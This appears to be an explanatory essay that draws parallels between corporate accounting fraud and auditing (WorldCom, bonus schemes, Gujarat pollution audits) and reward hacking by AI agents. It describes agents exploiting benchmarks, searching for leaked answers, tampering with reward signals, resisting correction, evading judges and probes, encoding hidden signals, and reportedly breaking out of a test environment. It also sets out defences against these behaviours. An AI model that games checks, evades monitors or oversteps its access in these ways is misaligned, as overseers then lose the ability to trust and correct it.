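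These figures depend on rules that recognize known kinds of cheating. Thaman manually checked 50 runs that the rules had cleared and found no missed cases, but newer models may cheat in ways the rules do not cover. Thaman expects protections will have to keep changing as models improve.

### Repairs to existing tests

Many tests of AI agents began without such protections. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to look for flaws in a test and then write a working exploit. On nine of ten widely used tests, the exploits earned a near-perfect score without solving any task. BenchJack found 219 flaws in total. The most damaging often arose because the agent and the scorer shared an environment, or because the scorer relied on a result that the agent could have written.

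Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent repair the tests. The repairs stopped nearly all the original exploits. But when BenchJack searched again, the share of tasks it could exploit had fallen by more than half on only four tests. On the others, it found new ways around the repairs.

The four tests that held up better already kept the agent well apart from the scorer, scored by fixed rules, and accepted answers only in a strict format. After up to three rounds of attack and repair, BenchJack could exploit fewer than 10 percent of their tasks, and none in two of the tests. The weaker tests need a new design because they ran the agent and the scorer in the same place, and a repair could block one trick but could not separate the agent from the scorer.

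A result of zero here means that this attacker found no further ways to cheat. Claude Code did both the attacking and the repairing, so the repairs may have missed the same flaws as the attacks. The percentages measure the share of tasks an agent *could* cheat on, which may be far higher than the share it would cheat on in ordinary use.

### Agents that keep trying

Restricting an agent's access can make cheating fail without stopping the agent from trying. *Coding or Cheating?* tested eight coding models in an environment from which its author had tried to remove every leaked answer. The models had no internet access and could read files but not change them. The project history contained nothing written after the bug they had to fix. Each model attempted 20 difficult tasks three times.

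Nearly every model looked for the official solution anyway. The models typically made an honest attempt first, then, when they got stuck, searched the project's history and the rest of the machine. One reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the answer might have been left behind. The environment blocked these attempts. On two of the easier tasks, no model searched. A ninth model, Claude Opus 4.8, served as a baseline and showed no clear attempt to find the solution on any task.

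The author thinks the models learned the habit of searching in training environments that did leak answers. That is plausible, but the experiment did not examine how the models were trained. Some of the searching may also have been innocent. The author counted looking through installed software as a possible attempt, but accepts that on one task this was probably normal engineering. The results do not cover OpenAI's models, which were not compatible with the experiment's software.

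If the habit explanation is right, locking one environment does not change what the agent will do in the next. The same searches on a programmer's own computer could reach private files and passwords. Failed attempts are therefore worth logging, even though they do not affect the record.

### Override at WorldCom

Locks and segregated duties fail most seriously when someone has the authority to override them. WorldCom, a US telephone company, made more than $9 billion of false or unsupported accounting entries between 1999 and 2002. *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003), an inquiry for the company's board, describes how this happened.

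On paper, WorldCom separated duties. One group approved spending on equipment and other long-lived assets, another tracked those assets, and General Accounting made the entries in the books. In 2001 and early 2002, finance chief Scott Sullivan had staff record $3.5 billion of ordinary running costs, mainly fees for carrying calls, as asset purchases. This raised reported profit because running costs reduce profit at once, while the cost of an asset is spread over many years. In the last quarter of 2001, WorldCom moved $841 million this way and reported a pre-tax profit of $401 million instead of a loss of $440 million.

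The entries did not follow the normal approval process, so the group that tracked assets had to add them to its records by hand. Segregation of duties should have stopped the scheme at this step. Several employees in the groups involved were worried about the entries, but they knew that the orders came from Sullivan and believed they would lose their jobs if they objected forcefully.

Some people did refuse. In early 2000, senior finance staff wanted to release $370 million that WorldCom had set aside for bills it expected to receive, which would raise profit by the same amount. Timothy Schneberger, a director responsible for some of those costs, refused to make the entry or reveal the account number. According to Schneberger, a colleague said the request came from "the Lord Emperor, God Himself", meaning Sullivan. General Accounting got the number from a junior analyst and made the entry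 itself.

That refusal wasn't enough, because General Accounting could also write to the account. It could enter hundreds of millions of dollars based on just an email or a spoken instruction. The only recorded support for a $239 million entry in the previous quarter was a sticky note with the amount on it.

WorldCom also had an internal audit department, but it reported partly to Sullivan. When it began reviewing call-carrying costs in July 2001, the company's controller had the employee in charge of system security block the auditors from the area that held the false adjustments. The auditors found the entries in June 2002, during a separate review of spending on assets that they continued although Sullivan discouraged it.

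The WorldCom case helps explain why Donelson and colleagues found that only firm-wide control weaknesses were linked to fraud. It also supports critics they quote, such as the accounting scholar William Kinney, who argued that better controls would do little against managers who override them or collude. But WorldCom's managers overrode controls that were already poor. A system that rejected large undocumented entries would have forced Sullivan to involve more people or forge more documents, and either would have raised the risk of discovery.

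An AI agent has the equivalent of Sullivan's authority when it is allowed to change permissions. Wang and colleagues found one test in which the agent's program had full administrator rights and a way to control the machine that hosted it, although the task required neither. An agent may also take access that nobody gave it. Fortune's *OpenAI says AI models escaped control hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into another company's servers in search of the test's answers. A developer who controls both the agent and the scorer can also override the separation between them, and may want a high score as much as Sullivan wanted a profit.

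### Closing the paths to the record

A designer can apply these lessons in three steps, illustrated here with the number game in which a coding agent must combine 2, 3 and 7 to make 42.

1. **List every path to the record.** For everything the scorer reads or runs, ask what would happen if the agent controlled it, as Wang and colleagues recommend. In the number game, the paths are the test program, the numbers and target in the answer file, and the expression itself. Add any stored answers the agent could read, and anyone with the power to overrule the scorer.
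2. **Close each path that the work does not need.** Keep the test program, the original numbers and any answers where the agent cannot reach them. The expression has to stay open because it is the agent's work. Then submit an empty answer, which should score zero, and have someone try to cheat. Repeat the attack after every repair.
3. **Score from a clean copy.** Take only the expression from the agent's files, put it into a fresh file with the original numbers and target, and run an untouched test program outside the agent's environment. The program should accept only numbers and arithmetic signs, because an expression that it runs as code could change the result.

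## Setting the reward so that altering the record does not pay

Sometimes an agent has to write part of the record used to judge it. A manager who knows the customers still has to estimate the bad debts, and a coding agent may have to write some of the tests used to judge its work. In such cases, a designer can try to set the reward so that the agent gains nothing by changing the record. Companies have tried this through the structure and timing of pay, and AI researchers through the way a system learns from its reward.

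### Bonus floors, caps and straight lines

Many bonus plans pay nothing until profit reaches a floor, and stop rising once it reaches a cap. Suppose a manager receives 10 percent of any profit between $1 million and $2 million, so the bonus can't exceed $100,000. The most useful manipulation then depends on the true profit:

| True profit | Honest bonus | Manipulation that helps the manager |
|---|---|---|
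| $600,000 | $0 | Book next year's losses now, since there is no bonus to lose |
| $1.5 million | $50,000 | Raise this year's profit, for 10 cents per dollar |
| $2.3 million | $100,000 | Push up to $300,000 of profit into next year |

Healy (1985), in *The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions*, compared the accruals of large US companies with the terms of their bonus plans. He found that managers tended to lower reported profit when it was below the plan's floor or above its cap, and to raise it in between. Holthausen, Larcker and Sloan (1995), in *Annual bonus schemes and the manipulation of earnings*, used confidential data on bonus plans and confirmed the result at the cap but not at the floor. They attributed Healy's result at the floor to his method. A company in a bad year often has low accruals anyway, because it writes off assets, so the evidence at the cap is more convincing.

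Michael Jensen proposed in *Paying People to Lie* (2003) that pay should rise in a straight line with performance, with no jump or bend at a budget target. If a manager always gets 10 percent of profit, moving $8,000 of profit from next year to this year adds $800 to this year's pay and takes $800 from next year's. The manager gains only by getting the money sooner.

Straight-line pay therefore removes most of the reason to shift profit between years, provided the manager is still there when the accrual reverses. It does not remove the reason to cancel research that would have paid off after they leave. As the cost model showed, an agent paid per unit still uses distortion and alteration whenever they are easy.

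### Deferral and clawback

A manager who expects to leave can take the $800 and let a successor bear the later loss. *Deferral* deals with this by holding back part of the bonus and making it depend on later results. If the firm pays on the two-year total, the $8,000 has no effect on the bonus, because the accrual has reversed by then. This works only if the false number becomes apparent within the deferral period, which may not happen with an inflated brand value.

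A *clawback* recovers pay a firm has already handed over. Under the SEC's Rule 10D-1, listing standards that took effect in October 2023 require companies on US exchanges to have a clawback policy. If a company has to correct its accounts because of a material error, it must recover any incentive pay its executives would not have received on the corrected numbers. The rule covers the three financial years before the correction became necessary and applies even if the executive did nothing wrong.

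Recovering only the excess pay is a weak deterrent. Suppose a false entry adds $800 to an executive's bonus, and there is a 20 percent chance that the company later corrects the entry and takes the $800 back. The executive still gains $640 on average. The expected gain never falls below zero, however high the chance of correction, so the deterrent has to come from something else, such as prosecution or a ruined career.

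A clawback also depends on an accounting error. If a manager cancels useful research, the books are accurate and there is nothing to correct. In *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management after Voluntary Adoption of Compensation Clawback Provisions*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015) examined whether managers switched to this kind of cut at companies that had adopted clawbacks before the rule required them. Accrual manipulation fell after adoption, but real earnings management rose, and the total of the two did not fall. Profitability and share performance improved at first, then reversed after about three years, as one would expect if managers had been cutting useful spending.

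These companies chose to adopt clawbacks, so something else about them may have changed at the same time. Companies that adopted one only because of the rule may also react differently. Still, the change was in the same direction as the shift after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which suggests that a board introducing a clawback should watch research budgets and production as well as accruals.

### Judging the future by the current reward function

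In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, an agent can flip the settings that determine its reward. A standard reinforcement-learning agent has a reason to do so because it maximizes the reward it will observe, and the altered settings will produce that reward. Everitt and colleagues analyze an alternative that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed, in which the agent judges every possible future by the reward function it has now. Let sₜ be the state at time t, θₜ the settings in force then, and k the present. The two agents choose the plan that maximizes:

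- Standard agent: the sum of R(sₜ; θₜ) over future times t
- Current-function agent: the sum of R(sₜ; θₖ) over future times t

The only difference is the subscript on θ. In the earlier example with one diamond and two rocks, flipping the rock setting and delivering everything scores 3 under the later settings but −1 under the current ones. The standard agent therefore flips the setting, while the current-function agent delivers only the diamond, which scores 1.

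This creates a problem if the present settings are wrong. In another version of the grid, the agent starts with settings that reward rocks and penalize diamonds, and the user corrects them if the agent walks past. Under these settings, delivering two rocks scores 2 and delivering the diamond scores −1. An agent that foresees how a correction would change its later behavior will avoid the user and gather rocks, so it resists correction even though it doesn't tamper with its settings.

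Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that is indifferent to correction. It plans as if it would keep following its current settings even if they were changed. A correction therefore does not affect the value of any plan, so the agent neither seeks out the user nor detours to avoid them. In the example, it walks past the user, receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

An indifferent agent has no reason to protect its settings from accidents either. That drawback seems acceptable for a designer who expects to make mistakes. The result holds only if the settings affect nothing except the reward. If other people could read them, for instance, the agent might change them to look more cooperative.

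An agent could instead treat the user's corrections as evidence of what the user wants. In the grid, it would go to the user as soon as possible if it trusted the information. But it might also press people for answers, or ignore a valid correction that it wrongly judged uninformative. Its behavior depends largely on the designer's assumptions about how users express their wishes.

None of this stops an agent from feeding false observations to an intact reward function, for example by taping a picture of a diamond to its camera. To address this, Everitt and colleagues discuss calculating the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that has taped up the picture still believes that the goal area is empty, so it gets no reward for the picture. This works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly and the beliefs include the facts that matter for the task.

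These designs fit today's language models poorly because they assume an agent that simulates possible futures and scores them with a reward function the designer can select. Most reinforcement learning for language models only strengthens whatever behavior scored well. The nearest practical equivalent is to grade the work with a copy of the scorer saved before the agent acted, such as a clean copy of test.py, but the designer must then control access again so that the agent can't alter that copy.

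### Approval for an action the agent did not take

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, start from the assumption that the agent can influence every channel through which it receives feedback. Their remedy is to stop an act of tampering from improving its own score. At each step:

1. The agent draws an action from its current behavior and carries it out.
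2. It separately draws another action, the *query*, from the same behavior, and does not carry it out.
3. A supervisor scores how good the query would have been, taking its long-term consequences into account.
4. Training makes the query more or less likely, depending on that score.

Suppose the agent can either work, which deserves a score of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever score the training program reads at that step. It currently does each half the time. These are the average scores that training would use:

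| Arrangement | Score for working | Score for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Score the action taken | 1 | 10 |
| Score a separate query | 6 | 5 |
| Score a separate query, but tampering raises only scores for tampering | 1 | 5 |

In the second row, a query about work is as likely to receive the false 10 points as a query about tampering. The false points raise both averages by 5, so work stays ahead by 1, its true advantage. Uesato and colleagues prove that this result holds whenever tampering adds the same amount to every query.

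That assumption fails in the last row. For example, an agent might persuade its supervisor that tampering is fine. Tampering then scores 10 times the probability that the agent tampers, so it scores lower than work only if that probability is below 10 percent. The method may still help if it starts before the agent has formed a habit of tampering, but it gives little protection against an agent that already tampers often and can argue for it. It also can't recover information that tampering has destroyed, as when every score reads 10 regardless of what the supervisor entered.

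The researchers tested the method in a simulated 3D room in which an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks in the room stored the feedback, so the agent could change its score by pushing a block. They counted an episode as tampering if the stored feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. These are their results, using the policy-gradient version of the approval methods:

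| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average points from apples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary learning from feedback the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Decoupled approval reduced tampering as much as secure feedback did, to 6 percent, and what remained may be mostly accidental bumps. But most of the improvement came from the switch to approval, which alone cut tampering from 78 to 18 percent. With approval, the agent no longer went out of its way to reach the blocks, although it still used them when they lay on its route. With another learning algorithm, Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26 to 12 percent.

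The supervisor in this experiment was a program trained on the true rewards, so it scored actions very accurately. Human supervisors would know less about which actions were good, and would have to imagine the consequences of actions that never happened. Training also took about 100 million steps, far more than people could score.

Coding agents pose a further difficulty for decoupled approval. Testing code submitted for approval means running it, which would give it a chance to tamper, so the supervisor would have to judge the code by reading it. Decoupled approval is therefore better suited to tasks in which a reviewer can assess a proposal in advance than to tasks that rely on automatic tests.

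### Approval at each step instead of credit for the outcome

An agent may do something early in a task that makes it easier for its later work to pass. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) studied this with a language model that wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. A judge scored whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem.

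Suppose the judge gives thorough and trivial tests the same score of 1, and the model earns another 1 if its code then passes them. Its code passes thorough tests half the time and trivial ones always. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits writing the tests with both rewards, so thorough tests are worth 1.5 on average and trivial tests 2. Training therefore favors trivial tests, even though the judge scores them no higher.

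MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) removes this link by crediting each step only with its own reward, which includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. In the example, both kinds of test are now worth 1, so the agent has no reason to prefer the trivial ones. An overseer who understood the value of coverage could give the thorough tests a higher score. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways the overseer recognizes as useful.

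Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings:

- **Tests and code.** Ordinary training produced overly simple tests and high measured reward, but poor results on separate, better tests. MONA had lower measured reward and better code.
- **Loan decisions.** A model summarized an application without mentioning nationality, then decided from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct answer every time and the applicant's cash flow 70 percent of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to describe the same finances more negatively for some nationalities, and to use that tone as a code. MONA reached about the best score possible without nationality.
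- **A camera and two boxes.** An agent on a small grid should push one box into a hole, where a camera ends the task. It can instead block the camera and push in both.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports that in the original project's released data for the grid, ordinary training led to cheating 91.5 percent of the time and intended behavior 7.7 percent of the time. With MONA, the rates were 0 and 99.9 percent.

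That near-perfect result used approval derived from a policy already known to be good. Heath also tried approval from simple learned classifiers, and the best of these runs never cheated but did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time. It had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most of Heath's settings had only one run. An agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to cheat, so this is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

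Approval of a step must not depend on what actually happens afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish each loan decision and used its result as the approval score. Cheating returned because the trained model learned to write summaries that steered the copy. A company would have the same problem if it asked a reviewer to assess a manager's decision but first showed them a profit figure the manager had manipulated.

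This is almost the opposite of deferral, which makes a manager's pay depend more on later results. Either can be right, depending on whether the later evidence is harder to falsify than the judgment available now. A false bad-debt estimate reverses when customers fail to pay, so later results expose it. But an agent that has weakened a test or blocked a camera has corrupted the later results too, so waiting for them would reward it.

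MONA does not prevent cheating that fits into one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognizes the test cases and returns stored answers. It could also mislead the overseer about the value of a step. Designers can shorten the steps until the overseer can judge each one, but this requires many more reviews.

Training an agent this way also limits its performance, because it will not learn good strategies that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016 that experts first took for a blunder. They advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because the possible harm was limited and developers could still detect and fix most reward hacking. The argument that harm is limited is weaker now that agents have broken into real companies' servers to find test answers.

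MONA is easier to apply to language models than current-function planning, and two of its three experiments used one. But many training tasks give a single reward at the end if hidden tests pass. To use MONA on these tasks, a developer would have to replace much of that signal with step-by-step judgments, and would lose some of the advantages of automatic tests.

### Penalties and the behavior that escapes them

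A penalty seems simpler than any of these designs. It works on managers partly because they can fear a punishment they have never experienced. An executive who reads about a prosecution may decide against a false entry, even one nobody would have found.

By default, a penalty in training has no such general effect. It makes the attempts that a detector catches less likely, but an undetected attempt keeps its full reward and becomes more likely. A model that reasons about its grader, as the late version of o3 seemed to, might respond more like a manager, but it might also reason about what the detector misses.

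The 84 percent in the apple-collecting experiment shows that this can fail badly. Uesato and colleagues had trained a detector that caught all the tampering by an agent it had not seen before, but that agent had no reason to avoid detection. They then subtracted a penalty from a new agent's reward whenever the detector indicated likely tampering, and ended the episode if the estimated probability passed 50 percent. The new agent learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered without triggering the cutoff in 46 percent of episodes.

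In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied penalties on a small language model, Qwen3-4B, working on programming problems. The instructions mentioned that a function called run_tests() would check the answer. If the model defined its own function with that name, its version replaced the real one, and the model could pass without solving anything. The researchers ran each setup ten times.

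The experiments used two kinds of detector. A *judge* is another language model that reads the answer, and a *probe* is a small program that reads the model's internal activity. A detector could trigger either a penalty or *screening*, which drops the suspicious attempt from training without penalizing it.

| Arrangement | Result |
|---|---|
| No detector, hard problems | All runs learned to cheat |
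| No detector, easier problems | 60% of runs learned to cheat |
| Simple penalty from a probe or judge | Most runs learned to cheat |
| Screening with perfect labels | 4 of 10 runs learned to cheat |
| Double-strength penalty that grows with a probe's suspicion | 40% of runs collapsed into worthless answers |

Training spread tampering even with perfect screening because the labels counted an attempt as cheating only if the real solution was wrong. Answers that solved the problem but also replaced the tests therefore stayed in the training data. To remove tampering, a designer has to label the act itself, even when the solution is correct.

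A rough calculation shows when a penalty is large enough. Passing the tests earned 3 points, code that compiled earned 0.5, and the standard penalty was 3. Suppose a detector is right 90 percent of the time, and let p be the chance that an honest attempt solves the problem. The average rewards are then:

- Replacing the tests: 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8
- Honest attempt: 0.5 + 3p − 0.1 × 3 = 0.2 + 3p

With p at 35 percent, honest work earns 1.25, which is clearly better than cheating. At 20 percent, honest work and cheating earn the same. The same penalty therefore deters cheating less on hard problems, because a model that rarely succeeds honestly gives up little reward by cheating. This supports Wong and colleagues' advice to include easier problems in training.

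The calculation assumes that the detector's mistakes are random. In simulations, detectors with random errors that were right only 70 or 90 percent of the time did at least as well as real detectors whose measured accuracy was at least as high. Real detectors make mistakes that follow a pattern, which the agent can learn during training. In training with a judge's penalty, the share of cheating answers with an explanation after the code rose from 5 to 29 percent, and the share with neatly labeled test output rose from 5 to 21 percent. Each feature was only weakly linked to fooling the judge, so neither explains most of the evasion.

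Probes failed in a different order. The model first produced kinds of cheating that the probe had never detected, and later its internal activity shifted so that the probe scored the same text as less suspicious. In one run with a very sensitive probe, the model never learned to cheat, but the probe's ability to detect cheating fell from 89 to 48 percent. The output looked fine, but the developers would have lost much of their ability to notice a later problem.

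Weak penalties had little effect, while strong ones mainly taught the model to avoid the detector. With probes, screening prevented the shift in internal activity, though some of those runs still learned to cheat. Screening did not help with judges. More capable judges remained more reliable, even though all the judges had scored about the same before training.

Wong and colleagues combined these lessons in two other tasks, making the detectors more sensitive, adding easier problems, and using either a stronger judge or screening with a probe. In a medical chat task, where the model could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis, the combination lowered the cheating rate by 22 to 23 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. In a biography task that rewarded even invented detail, the version with the judge lowered the rate by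 86 points and the version with the probe by only 9. All of these results come from one small model and loopholes the researchers already knew about, so a developer could not count on the same success with an unknown loophole in a larger model.

Uesato and colleagues suggest keeping the detector out of the reward and using it only to decide whether to deploy the finished system. The agent then gets no training signal for evading it. Developers still select for evasion to some degree if they discard each model that fails and try again until one passes, but a few such rounds are far less likely to produce it than millions of penalized attempts.

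## Choosing who checks the record and who pays them

Approval, screening and audits all rely on a checker who judges independently. WorldCom's internal audit department reported partly to the finance chief who ordered the false entries. A checker can be separate from the agent on an organization chart and still repeat the agent's record.

The party being checked may choose the checker and pick a lenient one. It may pay the checker, who then risks losing a client by reporting bad news. It may also control what the checker sees, or edit the report before anyone else reads it. An AI grader built on the same model as the agent may also share the agent's mistakes, even when no one pressures it.

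### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to choose and pay auditors comes from factories. Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to file a yearly environmental audit with the state regulator. Each plant hires and pays its auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons and measures pollutants in the plant's water and air.

The rules already barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors had apparently skipped some of the measurements.

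Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator over two years. They randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules:

| | Ordinary audit | Reformed audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Random assignment |
| Who pays | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central fund, 45,000 rupees whatever the result |
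| Repeat measurements | None that auditors knew of | Unannounced, for 20% of readings |
| Pay for accuracy, second year only | None | 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

Engineering colleges that never audited these plants took the repeat measurements, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. Late in the second year, the researchers also had the colleges measure a sample of ordinary plants without telling the auditors, which let the researchers compare honesty in the two groups.

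Under the ordinary system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked less suspicious than a very clean result. The reform reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully at plants under the reform, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest auditors.

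The plants also became cleaner, because honest audits gave them a reason to cut pollution. In a separate survey about six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with reformed audits. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that each change depended on the others. Without repeat measurements, a plant could still have bribed a well-paid auditor. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still have brought in business. And a randomly assigned auditor on the old fee could not have afforded to do the work.

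Higher pay alone probably does not explain the improvement in reporting. The researchers estimated that an honest audit cost about 26,000 rupees more than a fake one, while the reform raised the fee by only 21,000. An auditor would therefore still have earned more by inventing the readings, as long as nobody checked. There is also some evidence, though not from random assignment, that the accuracy bonus improved reporting further in the second year.

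The auditors' bonus depended on a score that they could in principle have gamed. For each pollutant, the formula subtracted the repeat reading from the auditor's reading and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the repeat readings. It then averaged the results across pollutants. If an auditor reported one air pollutant one standard deviation too low and another one standard deviation too high, the errors would cancel out and give a perfect score of zero. Averaging the absolute errors would prevent this.

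Plants in both groups also knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day. An honest auditor might then record a low reading that looked false when the college returned unannounced and measured a higher one. This could explain some of the apparent lies, but not the cluster of readings just below the limit or the fees too low to pay for the measurements. The study covers small and medium-sized plants in one state, and regulators elsewhere may be less willing to punish violations.

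### Village roads in Indonesia

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied over 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. In some of them, he raised the chance of a government audit from 4 percent to 100 percent. He measured missing spending as the gap between what officials said a road cost and what independent engineers estimated it cost, so the measure did not depend on the auditors' findings.

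Audits reduced the share of road spending that went missing from 27.7 to 19.2 percent, according to *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials. Officials put more materials into the roads, while the prices they reported stayed the same. Many people considered the auditors' agency corrupt, so even a checker of doubtful honesty can help if the people being checked can't be sure of buying a good report. But more than two-thirds of the missing spending remained, even though every team in the audited group knew an audit was coming.

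Some officials may also have switched to other favors. Olken found that relatives of project officials were more likely to get jobs on audited projects. This favor is safer under an audit because a relative who does the work for the normal wage leaves no money missing from the accounts. The fall in missing spending may therefore overstate the fall in corruption, though missing money and jobs for relatives are hard to add together.

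Olken also tried to get villagers to do the checking by inviting them to meetings where officials accounted for the money and, in some villages, giving them anonymous comment forms. The invitations had almost no effect on corruption. The forms reduced it only when schools rather than local officials distributed them. Officials who hand out the forms can leave out the people most likely to complain, so they partly control what the villagers' answers show.

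More participation reduced missing wages but not missing materials, as Olken explains in an earlier version of the paper. A worker notices an unpaid wage but has less reason to find out how much gravel is under the road. Materials made up three-quarters of spending, so the villagers had little effect on the total amount missing.

In *Monitoring Corruption*, a reanalysis, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) found that participation had a large effect in villages without an audit and none in villages with one, which suggests that the average hides a difference between the two groups. They argue that people make less effort to monitor officials when they expect the government to do it. If so, adding a second checker may help less than it does when used alone.

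### Limits and audits in the laboratory

Instead of paying for a checker, a regulator could limit how far managers may adjust the earnings they report. *Financial Reporting Regulation in the Laboratory*, published in *Management Science*, compares the two approaches in a controlled experiment. A tight limit and the possibility of an audit each made reported earnings more informative and market prices more accurate. A weak limit made earnings less informative and prices less accurate.

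Audits and limits both worked, but audits raised overall welfare more because they suppressed manipulation. Limits led participants to spend too much on *costly signals*, which are expensive actions that demonstrate a firm's quality because a weaker firm would find them harder to copy. If a strong firm spends $50,000 on such a signal to set itself apart from a weak one, investors may learn which firm is stronger, but the firm can't recover the money.

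This favors auditing over limits, provided the audit works. Auditors like those under Gujarat's ordinary system would prevent very little manipulation. The laboratory experiment also leaves out the years of dealings in which an auditor comes to depend on a client, so it does more to explain why regulators want audits than how to keep auditors honest.

### Company auditors

Company auditing is closer to Gujarat's old system than to the reformed one. In the United States, a committee of the company's board chooses the audit firm and the company pays it. After Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act placed auditors of public companies under a nonprofit overseer that can inspect, investigate and fine them. It also restricted the other services they may sell to the companies they audit. Three former SEC chairmen supported mandatory rotation of audit firms, but as Duflo and colleagues note, Congress did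 not adopt it. The partner in charge must change every five years, but the firm can stay.

Research on these rules is mostly observational. Richard Frankel and colleagues reported in 2002 that companies that paid their auditors relatively more for other services had larger discretionary accruals and more often narrowly beat forecasts. Hollis Ashbaugh and colleagues replied in 2003 that the accruals result depended on how researchers adjusted for company performance, and found no systematic evidence that the fees compromised auditors. A company that buys a lot of advice may be growing or restructuring, which also affects its accruals, so these comparisons can't establish whether the fees compromised its auditor.

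Results on rotation are mixed as well. Clive Lennox and colleagues found in 2014 that Chinese auditors demanded more corrections in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. This makes sense if partners are more careful when a successor will soon see their work. But Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy found in 2004 that fraudulent reporting was more common in the first three years of an audit firm's work for a client, perhaps because a new auditor knows the business less well. In Gujarat, compulsory rotation of audit firms did not prevent widespread false reporting. Each plant still chose its next auditor, so a firm with a reputation for strictness would lose business whether or not it had to rotate.

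The evidence for inspection is somewhat stronger. Some countries let the American audit regulator inspect local auditors of companies listed in the United States, and others refused. Phillip Lamoreaux reported in 2016 that auditors open to inspection reported serious problems at their clients more often, and that those clients showed less earnings management. Countries that allow inspections may differ in other ways from those that refuse, but the result agrees with the repeat measurements in Gujarat.

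Credit ratings allow a cleaner comparison of payment arrangements. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Günter Strobl and Han Xia of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Because both agencies rated the same companies, differences between companies explain less of the gap.

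### Graders from the agent's own model family

An AI grader has no fee to lose, but it may resemble the agent it grades. Developers often score a model's work with the same model or another version of it. Shashwat Goel and colleagues reported in 2025 that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for differences in ability.

Similar mistakes matter because they make a second opinion less useful. Suppose two graders each miss a share q of the agent's cheating, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

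q² + ρ × q × (1 − q).

If two graders each miss 20 percent of manipulated records and their misses are unrelated, only 4 percent of those records get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.6, 13.6 percent do. If they miss exactly the same records, 20 percent do, the same as with one grader.

Using a grader from another company helps, but perhaps less than one would hope. In a large 2025 comparison of models, Elliot Kim and colleagues found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models from the same developer tended to share more errors, but the more accurate models had strongly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

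A designer can check for favoritism by having two model families grade each other's work as well as their own. Suppose the average scores are:

| Grader | Work by family A | Work by family B |
|---|---|---|
| Family A | 80 | 70 |
| Family B | 72 | 72 |

Grader A scores A's work 8 points higher than grader B does, but scores B's work 2 points lower. The difference, 8 − (−2) = 10 points, is the two graders' combined favoritism, because general strictness and real differences in quality cancel out. Identifying which grader is responsible would require a sample of scores from somebody outside both families. The test also can't detect errors that both families share.

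*Collusion* would be worse than leniency, because the agent and the grader would coordinate against the designer. An agent can sometimes exploit a related grader without any agreement, as the model in the MONA loan experiment did when it steered a fixed copy of itself. The OpenAI agents on the unapproved bulletin board coordinated with each other, but that does not show that a grader would coordinate with an agent.

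One safeguard is to plant cases with a known answer. Duflo and colleagues describe a theoretical contract David Rahman proposed in 2012, in which the employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. For an AI grader, the designer would add work that contains deliberate cheating to the work being graded. A grader that overlooks one cheat in ten has about a 12 percent chance of catching all the planted cases if there are 20, and about a 1 percent chance if there are 44. The planted cases must look like the agent's real work, because a grader that can recognize them could be strict only when tested.

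### Outside assessors inside AI companies

AI companies also check their own models and decide what to publish about them. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside their companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for this access. Assessors who see only the finished model can't catch problems that arise earlier, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

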